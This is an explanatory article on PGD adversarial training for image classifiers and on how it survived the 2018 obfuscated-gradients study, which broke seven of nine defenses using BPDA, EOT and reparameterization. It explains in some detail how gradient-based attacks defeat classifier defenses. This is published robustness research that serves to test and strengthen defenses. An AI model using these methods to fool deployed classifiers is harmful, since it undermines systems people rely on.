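# How PGD adversarial training survived Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's obfuscated gradients analysis

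## Adversarial examples and PGD adversarial training as proposed in 2017

PGD adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. During training, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) alters each image to mislead the current network, which then learns from the altered image with its correct label. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defenses from the ICLR machine learning conference and broke seven of them wholly or in part, but the MIT group's robustness claims held up.

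An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier misclassifies it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so that the network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). They changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

Their explanation starts with a classifier that computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values. With ε at about 3% of the brightness range, the score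 rises by roughly 96m. Changing 96 values of average weight from black to full brightness would have the same effect, but here no single value changes enough to notice.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and how far an input may change. Mądry and colleagues measured change by the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any one value. The set of all inputs within distance ε of the original is called the ε-ball. Under this distance it is a box, because each value can move by up to ε regardless of the others. For CIFAR-10 they set ε = 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

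In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and its defense. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, but may build adversarial examples on a similar network and hope that they transfer to the target. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the ε-ball.

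The overestimate can be very large under gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help find them. For instance, if a network rounds its inputs to a few coarse levels, its loss becomes a staircase. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it makes no progress, even when the next stair is close by. One symptom is that a model resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows more. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this pattern in networks trained against a one-step attack.

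### FGSM and PGD

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and moves the parameters downhill. An attacker can use the same calculation the other way round, holding the parameters fixed and moving the pixels uphill. The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

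Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full ε. For logistic regression, which is a linear model, this is exactly the worst change within the box. In a deep network, the slope at x may be a poor predictor of the loss at the far side of the box. Carlini and Wagner noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

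PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the ε-ball back to the nearest allowed value. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated small steps. Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point in the ball.

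With ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale (8/255 on the unit scale), a pixel with the value 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the loss rises with brightness at the original image, FGSM sets the pixel to 128 and stops. PGD starts at a random value in the range, say 125, and moves in steps of 2 (2/255). If the slope is positive, the first step takes the pixel to 127. If it is positive again, the second step gives 129, which the projection brings back to 128. By now the other 3,071 values in the image have moved too, and the slope for this pixel may have changed sign. If it is negative for three steps, the pixel falls to 126, 124 and 122; if it then turns positive for two, the pixel ends its seven steps at 126. FGSM could not have produced that value, since it computes the slope only once and moves the pixel to an edge of the range. Both attacks also keep every pixel between 0 and 255, so a pixel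 at 252 can rise only to 255.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking PGD Attack* that taking the sign of the gradient discards information about how steep each slope is. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because the step size is easier to set when every step has the same known length.

### The min-max problem

The MIT group wrote the aim of a robust classifier as one formula:

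min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes δ, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change that raises the loss most for fixed parameters. The outer minimization is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. Earlier attacks and defenses also fit this form. For example, FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner maximization.

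A low enough inner maximum guarantees that an image has no adversarial example within the ball. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the true maximum over the ball is below ln 2, about 0.69, then p stays above one half for every allowed change, so the network always picks the correct class.

A high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Volkan Cevher of EPFL gives an example in his 2023 lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Suppose a picture of a dog can be changed in two ways. One leaves the network 49% sure of "dog" and 51% sure of "cat", which is a mistake with a loss of 0.71. The other leaves it 26% sure of "dog" and 24%, 25% and 25% sure of three other classes, which is still a correct answer but has a loss of 1.35. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore favors the second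 change, even though only the first causes a mistake.

Before 2017, Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on clean images and FGSM examples in equal parts. Mądry's group replaced every training image with the output of PGD, a much stronger attack. Each training step draws a small batch of images, runs PGD on each of them against the current parameters, and updates the network as usual with the parameter gradient at the altered images. With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

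For CIFAR-10, training used PGD with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, from a random start. One start per image was enough in each pass through the data, since the next pass would draw another. The network was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with layers ten times wider than usual. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% under a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps. With ordinary training, the same network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly and 3.5% under the attack. Mądry and colleagues called the resistance significant "but still far from satisfactory".

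A boundary that separates whole boxes has to bend more than one that separates single points, and the group found that small networks could not learn it. Some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate.

### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The guarantee depends on the true inner maximum, but PGD finds only a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss. A network's jagged loss surface may have many local maxima, some much higher than others. To see how much this matters, the MIT group started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five examples from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising.

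The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped between any two end points, so they were separate peaks. Yet the peaks had almost the same height, with no outliers. This held both in ordinary networks and in those trained against PGD, where the peaks were much lower.

From this the group conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better maxima than PGD does. A network that resists PGD should then resist every such "first-order" attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher must withstand any attacker with a realistic amount of computing time. Since nearly all large-scale optimization in machine learning uses gradients, they considered first-order attacks a broad enough class to cover every attack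 then in use.

The restarts are good evidence that one PGD run does about as well as many. They are weaker evidence about the true maximum, because all 100,000 runs follow gradients. If a network masked its gradients, the runs could agree with one another and all be far too low. The starts also cannot cover a box with 3,072 dimensions, and Mądry and colleagues said that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. The conjecture also doesn't cover larger or different kinds of change, or attackers who search without gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected such attackers to do worse because they have less information, but this assumes that the gradients are informative. The 2017 abstract referred to a guarantee against "any adversary"; in the conference version, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries".

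### Danskin's theorem and the error in Corollary A.2

Even a perfect attack would leave a question about the outer half. The procedure computes the parameter gradient as if the altered image were fixed. But when the parameters change, so does the worst-case image, and it is not obvious that the step lowers the worst-case loss. The MIT group's justification was a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. For a loss that is smooth in the parameters, the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is

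φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ, y)

where S*(θ) is the set of changes that reach the maximum. If only one change does, the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient at that change. Over a very small step the worst case barely moves, so training can treat it as fixed.

Mądry and colleagues went further in Corollary A.2, stating that the negative of the parameter gradient at *any* worst-case change is a descent direction for φ, as long as it is not zero. This is false when several changes tie for worst. The proof shows that φ rises along the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That conclusion would follow if φ were smooth, but φ can have a kink, where it may rise in both directions.

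When two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, training on one of them can raise the worst-case loss. For example, if the two losses are θ and −θ, the worst-case loss is max(θ, −θ), and the two tie at θ = 0. The first loss has gradient 1, so training on it lowers θ to, say, −0.1. The second loss is then 0.1, so the worst-case loss has risen from 0 to 0.1. Training on the second change instead also raises the worst-case loss, and a smaller step only makes the rise smaller.

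Zero is already the best value of θ here, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, the error can also miss a step that would have helped. Suppose the two losses are a + 2b and a − 2b, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and start from a = b = 0. With a step size of 0.1, a step against the first gradient leads to a = −0.1 and b = −0.2, which raises the second loss from 0 to 0.3. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), leads to a = −0.1 and b = 0, which lowers both losses to −0.1.

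Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published the counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). They also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which works much like the average above. DDi finds several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the combination of their gradients that best lowers the worst-case loss.

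Near-ties look common. Cevher, a co-author of that paper, shows in the slides of a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, that PGD runs from different starts find clearly different changes to the input with similar losses. The MIT group had found the same with its own restarts. That result made the inner problem look easy, but it also makes the corollary's error harder to dismiss. At a near-tie, a small enough step still lowers the worst-case loss, but a step of practical size can overshoot the kink.

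In practice the effect seems to be small. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network). PGD training still did better in networks with batch normalization and the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink, and they could not explain why. Cevher remarks in his lecture that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

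Part of the theoretical explanation is that training can succeed without improving at every step. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan studied methods that, like PGD training, take gradient steps at an approximate inner maximum. They proved that, for a smooth loss and a suitable step size, the parameters come close to a point where the worst-case loss is nearly stationary. The remaining error depends on how far the attack falls short of the true maximum.

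*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) shows these rises in a simpler model, logistic regression, where the worst-case loss has an exact formula containing the absolute value of every weight. Each absolute value |w| is max(w, −w), which has the same kink as before. The paper proves that on some datasets the worst-case loss goes up at infinitely many steps when the step size is constant. The loss still tends to zero whenever some linear classifier can separate the classes under every allowed change, but no single limit on how long this takes holds for all datasets.

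For logistic regression, the inner maximum is known. For a deep network, a poor solution to the inner problem can do more harm than a tie for the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient is zero at a point short of the maximum, so training stops. Mądry and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the theorem to an attacker confined to a region around the local maximum that PGD finds, small enough that no point in it has a higher loss. The training step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but this doesn't guarantee anything about the rest of the ε-ball.

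## The 2018 obfuscated gradients analysis of nine defenses

No theorem proves that PGD adversarial training is robust across the whole ε-ball, so the case for it rests on attacks, preferably by people who did not design the defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made such attacks on defenses from ICLR 2018. Carlini and Wagner were at the University of California, Berkeley. Athalye was at MIT, like Mądry's group, and the three thank Mądry for comments on an early draft.

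### Choice of papers and rules of attack

In their conference slides, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018. Their case study covered the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with provable claims, by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and by Aman Sinha and colleagues, as well as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, which claimed only black-box robustness. They included a paper by Xingjun Ma and colleagues that offered a way to detect adversarial examples but did not call it a defense.

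The first version of the analysis, from February 2018, covered eight papers and found obfuscated gradients in seven. The final version added a ninth, on cascade adversarial training, which had none, making the total seven of nine.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under its own threat model. Exceeding the limit a defense's designers set often makes the classifier easy to fool, but that would not disprove their claims. All the attacks were white-box, but if a defense used random numbers, the attacker knew only their distribution, not the values drawn.

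The attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps, using PGD for ℓ∞ limits and an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner for ℓ2 limits, which bound the root-mean-square change across the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, any wrong answer on a test image counted as a success. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as two breeds of dog, so the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class for each of 1,000 images.

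Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from how a defense is built, and they distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training. They found three kinds of obfuscated gradients and matched each with an attack.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) works around this problem. A network computes its output in a forward pass, running the image through each layer in turn, and computes gradients in a backward pass through the layers in reverse. BPDA keeps the original step in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth substitute in the backward pass.

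In the simplest case, a defense cleans each image with a preprocessor g and passes the result to an ordinary classifier f. A cleaned image should look much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x and the slope of g is roughly 1. The attacker can then use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute in the forward pass too would mean attacking a different network. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

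Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, was proposed by Jacob Buckman and colleagues. It replaces a pixel value x with a row of l digits, where the k-th digit is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, both 0.66 and 0.68 become 1111110000. Raising 0.68 by 0.031, to 0.711, would change the seventh digit to 1. But the encoding's slope at 0.68 is zero, so the true gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to move the pixel.

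For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding the substitute's value up gives back the original digit. Their paper rounds it down, which would make every digit 0. For a pixel at 0.68, the substitute has a slope of 1 for the first six digits and 0 for the other four. The attacker adds up the slopes of the loss with respect to those six digits and raises the pixel if the sum is positive. Once the pixel passes 0.7, the next forward pass uses the real code with seven ones, so each step is based on the actual defended network.

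Buckman and colleagues' own attack on thermometer encoding reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, no better than a network without the encoding. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, less than one that used adversarial training alone.

The defenses in two other papers had shattered gradients. In one, Chuan Guo and colleagues altered ImageNet images before classifying them, for example by compressing them as JPEGs or rebuilding them from patches of clean images. Their strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy in their own tests, but the new attacks reduced this to 0%. For JPEG compression, the attackers only had to treat the slope of the compression step as 1. Rebuilding images from patches also involved random choices, so the attackers combined BPDA with the averaging described below.

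Ma and colleagues' detector measures how far an input lies from its nearest neighbors inside the network. Gradient descent works badly against it because the set of nearest neighbors changes as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues got past it with ordinary adversarial examples made on the undefended network, which they optimized until the network was very confident in the wrong class. The detector classified 97% of these as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

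### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one draw may be of little use for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017, attacks the average over all draws. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

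The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling a few transformations at every step.

Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. They attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible".

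The adversarial examples from that attack were tuned to the few chosen patterns and often failed on others. EOT draws new patterns at each step, so it can cover the whole distribution without running every pattern. It reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten draws.

Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off units inside the network, mostly those with weak signals. Dhillon's team had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported 9% accuracy at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

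That result contained an error. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that SAP averages its answer over many forward passes, a step Carlini had left out when he rebuilt it. To keep accuracy on clean images at about 83%, he had to draw twice as many units as the designers prescribed, which weakened the defense. Against a correct version with 100 passes per image, the 2018 attack failed, reaching the chosen wrong class for fewer than half the images even after 10,000 steps.

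Dhillon and Carlini then tested SAP against adversarial examples made on the same network without it, and 70% succeeded. They therefore used the undefended network for the backward pass, as in BPDA, and this attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. They warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse when the substitute for the backward pass is chosen carelessly.

The conclusion about SAP still held, but the episode weakens any argument that a defense is robust just because it survived the analysis. A correctly implemented SAP would have kept its claimed accuracy in 2018, as PGD adversarial training did, and would have been broken by a different attack two years later.

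### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so a long computation can make a gradient too small or too large to be useful. Over a hundred steps, a slope of 0.9 at each step shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a slope of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000 times. Defenses that run an optimization loop on each image before classifying it have this problem.

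Reparameterization lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the loop. Suppose the loop g maps any image to one of a restricted set of "natural" images. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h that produces only images from that set, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). Since the loop should leave these images unchanged, the attacker can search over z using only the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

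Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator G, a network that turns a random vector z into a picture resembling the training data. To classify an image x, the defense searches by gradient descent for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, and classifies that picture instead. This is meant to remove the adversarial change, which the generator should be unable to reproduce. Its designers attacked it by computing gradients through the whole search. They fooled their strongest model on fewer than 5% of images even with no limit on the size of the change, whereas a working attack should always succeed under that condition.

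Athalye and colleagues used the generator itself as h and minimized

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated picture close to the original, the second is low when the classifier gets it wrong, and c sets the balance. The attack found adversarial examples for every MNIST digit tested, with changes only about 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. Each example is already a generated picture, so a perfect projector, one that always finds the closest generated picture, would return it unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong.

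The actual Defense-GAN projects images imperfectly. Its search starts from random points and stops at an approximate answer, so it replaces the adversarial picture with a slightly different one that loses the adversarial effect. The attackers therefore used BPDA, running the real search on the forward pass and treating its slope as 1 on the backward pass. The attack succeeded on only 45% of images. The remaining accuracy comes from the imprecision of the search, and the principle behind the defense offers no protection.

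PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses an image-generating model to move each input toward a more probable picture nearby. Song and colleagues thought vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required ruled out an attack on the complete system. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

### Results

| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Limit on change | Accuracy left |
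|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbor detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic Activation Pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
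| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The limits assume pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is nearly the same as the MIT group's ε = 8/255. The paper's text gives the limit for the input transformations as 0.05, but its table gives 0.005. These figures exclude the versions of thermometer encoding, the input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend that included adversarial training.

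Rows on different datasets cannot be compared, because MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is a much harder one. Defense-GAN's 55% on MNIST therefore doesn't show that it is more robust than PGD adversarial training, which kept 47% on CIFAR-10. Five rows use CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, and the next best of these after PGD adversarial training was PixelDefend, which kept 9%. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network and found the combination no more robust than the network alone.

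The 47% is slightly above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with their own 20-step PGD attack, so the new attacks gave no reason to lower the original claim. Athalye and colleagues wrote that their attacks "do succeed with some probability" but do not invalidate the claims. They said they believed that the method does not obfuscate gradients, and noted that the MIT group had already checked for every warning sign on their list. In the slides they wrote more bluntly, "We were not able to break it at all". They also pointed out that one successful attack is enough to break a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

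Cascade adversarial training was the other method without obfuscated gradients. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that multi-step adversarial examples transfer well between networks trained in the same way. They therefore trained one network, made multi-step examples against it, and used these to train a second network. The second network also trained on one-step examples made against itself, which take little compute to make. An extra loss term kept the network's internal representations of each clean image and the altered copy close together.

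Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for this method either, but the claims were modest because Na and colleagues had already used a strong attack. The method's usable gradients make it easier to test but do not make it robust. In Na and colleagues' own test on 100 images, only 15 withstood changes of up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.015. PGD adversarial training kept over 70% at that limit. One likely reason for the difference is that the cascade's multi-step examples come from an earlier, fixed network, while PGD finds new ones against the current parameters at every update.

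Later in 2018, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* described the MIT group's method as the only defense the analysis had not broken. That was true of the February version of the analysis, but in the final version two defenses remained unbroken.

### The two reservations and their later history

Athalye and colleagues qualified their verdict with two reservations. One was that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet. They cited *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial examples using 50 machines. At ε = 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, the classifier labeled 74% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 7.5% under a multi-step attack. Training on multi-step examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.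 Kurakin and colleagues suggested that robustness to such examples might require much larger models.

By March 2018, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) had scaled PGD adversarial training to ImageNet for the first time. The training used 53 machines with one GPU each, including three backups, and processed 1,600 images at a time. Researchers later found methods that needed less computation. The software toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) includes two of them, one based on FGSM.

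Robust ImageNet models are now common. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 of them at ε = 4/255. They keep between 26% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and classify 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarially trained models are still considerably less accurate on unaltered images than standard models, even those of the same architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of how robust models sort images, added 17 robust classifiers from a public leaderboard to its four main ones. Scale is therefore no longer a barrier, although the usual perturbation limit on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10.

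The other reservation was that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited protection under other distance measures. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) provided the evidence. The MIT group had invited attacks on their MNIST network with a limit of ε = 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit and used an attack that keeps the sum of all changes small, so it alters few pixels but can turn one from black to white. They made the examples on three undefended networks, without using the MIT network's gradients, and fooled it on up to 99.8% of 1,000 test images.

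These examples lie outside the threat model, so they do not contradict the ℓ∞ claim, but they cast doubt on a secondary claim about ℓ2 robustness. Mądry and colleagues had also tested the MNIST network with PGD under an ℓ2 limit (here the straight-line distance between images, without averaging over pixels) and reported quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. At one setting, Sharma and Chen's black-box attack succeeded on 94.5% of images with an average ℓ2 distance of 4.2. Some changes were larger than this average, but PGD had probably missed many adversarial examples within the 4.5 limit.

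Enlarging the ℓ∞ box does not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network with ε = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered digits, about what it would get by always giving the same answer.

A more practical remedy is to change the set S in the min-max formula. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) uses seven types of ImageNet network trained with PGD inside an ℓ2 ball, following a recipe that Hadi Salman and colleagues published in 2020. Each training image gets three attack steps, each of size two-thirds of ε. A designer can choose which distance to defend against, but the training objective covers only the chosen ball.

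## Why training against PGD did not produce masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues judged that PGD adversarial training leaves a network's gradients usable, but nothing in the min-max objective requires this. A network trained on an attack's output can lower its training loss by becoming robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much, or by developing a loss surface on which the attack finds only harmless images even though harmful ones exist.

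### The degenerate minimum

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes both outcomes for training on a one-step attack such as FGSM. Write x′ for the image that FGSM produces. In a robust network,

L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

FGSM comes close to the worst allowed change, and even that change does no harm. The other solution, a "degenerate" minimum, satisfies

L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

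The loss at x′ is again near zero, but FGSM misses points in the ε-ball where the loss is much higher. A large enough network can represent either solution. Florian Tramèr and his co-authors compare the degenerate one to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted.

They found this solution in the ImageNet classifier that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step examples. In an ordinary network of the same design, Inception v3, the average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the adversarially trained network it was 0.02. On the ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, at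 0.17 compared with 0.10, but they were a poor guide to where the loss was high because the loss surface curved sharply close to each image.

A small random step was enough to escape the curved region. With a limit of 16/256, the white-box one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images. When Tramèr's team used half of that limit for a random step and the other half for a gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps of the same sizes gave 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient.

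Besides teaching the network to recognize the attack's output, training had weakened the attack itself. One-step examples made on this network caused another network, Inception v4, to misclassify 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3.

### One step and many steps

A network can defeat FGSM with a misleading gradient at only one point per image, the image itself. PGD starts from a different random point each time and uses gradients from many points, so the network would need misleading gradients across much of the ball of allowed perturbations around the image.

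Suppose the loss rises with the brightness of one pixel from −8 to +8, except in a small dip around the original value, where it falls. FGSM computes the slope inside the dip and moves the pixel to −8, the least harmful value. A PGD run that starts at +3 follows the rising slope to +8. A run that starts at −3 may still get stuck at the edge of the dip, but a later pass will draw a different starting point. Eventually the network trains on the high-loss input at +8, and the dip no longer lowers its training loss.

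This explains what researchers observed but has not been proved. A random start alone is not enough to prevent masked gradients. Tramèr's team trained an MNIST network on one-step examples with a random first step. The network classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of images under a 20-step PGD attack.

Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training their wide CIFAR-10 network, all tested with ε = 8:

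| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The second network had the highest accuracy of the three against FGSM, but PGD fooled it on every image. It even classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbations, which vary so little that a network can learn to recognize them. Adding a random step before FGSM made little difference, leaving accuracy at 95.0%, but FGSM examples made on the ordinary network reduced it to 53.7%.

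The FGSM-trained network therefore masked its gradients only from one-step attacks, and PGD could still use them. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often close to linear across the ball at smaller values of ε. When it is, FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD's extra steps make training take several times more computation, so researchers kept trying to make one-step training work. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported success with FGSM from a random start. It also gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the usual failure of one-step training, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images.

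*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a typical case on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack collapsed, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The network had overfitted to the attack rather than memorized the training images.

The collapse looks like a sudden move from the robust solution to the degenerate one. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. In a much smaller network, one filter caused most of the drop, and setting its weights to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

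A random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested PGD's contribution more directly by training with FGSM without a random start and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. With a random start but no PGD, it collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. The likely reason is that PGD finds high-loss inputs that FGSM misses, so the degenerate solution is no longer a minimum of the training loss.

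One-step training with FGSM remained unreliable in 2025. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) trained networks from scratch on the Caltech256 image dataset with ε = 8. FGSM training ended with almost no accuracy under PGD, while PGD training stayed robust. Both methods were stable up to ε = 12 when they fine-tuned small parts of a pretrained network. The outcome of FGSM training can also vary with the random seed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) ran one FGSM recipe on CIFAR-10 with three seeds. One run collapsed, and the other two reached about 49% accuracy under AutoAttack.

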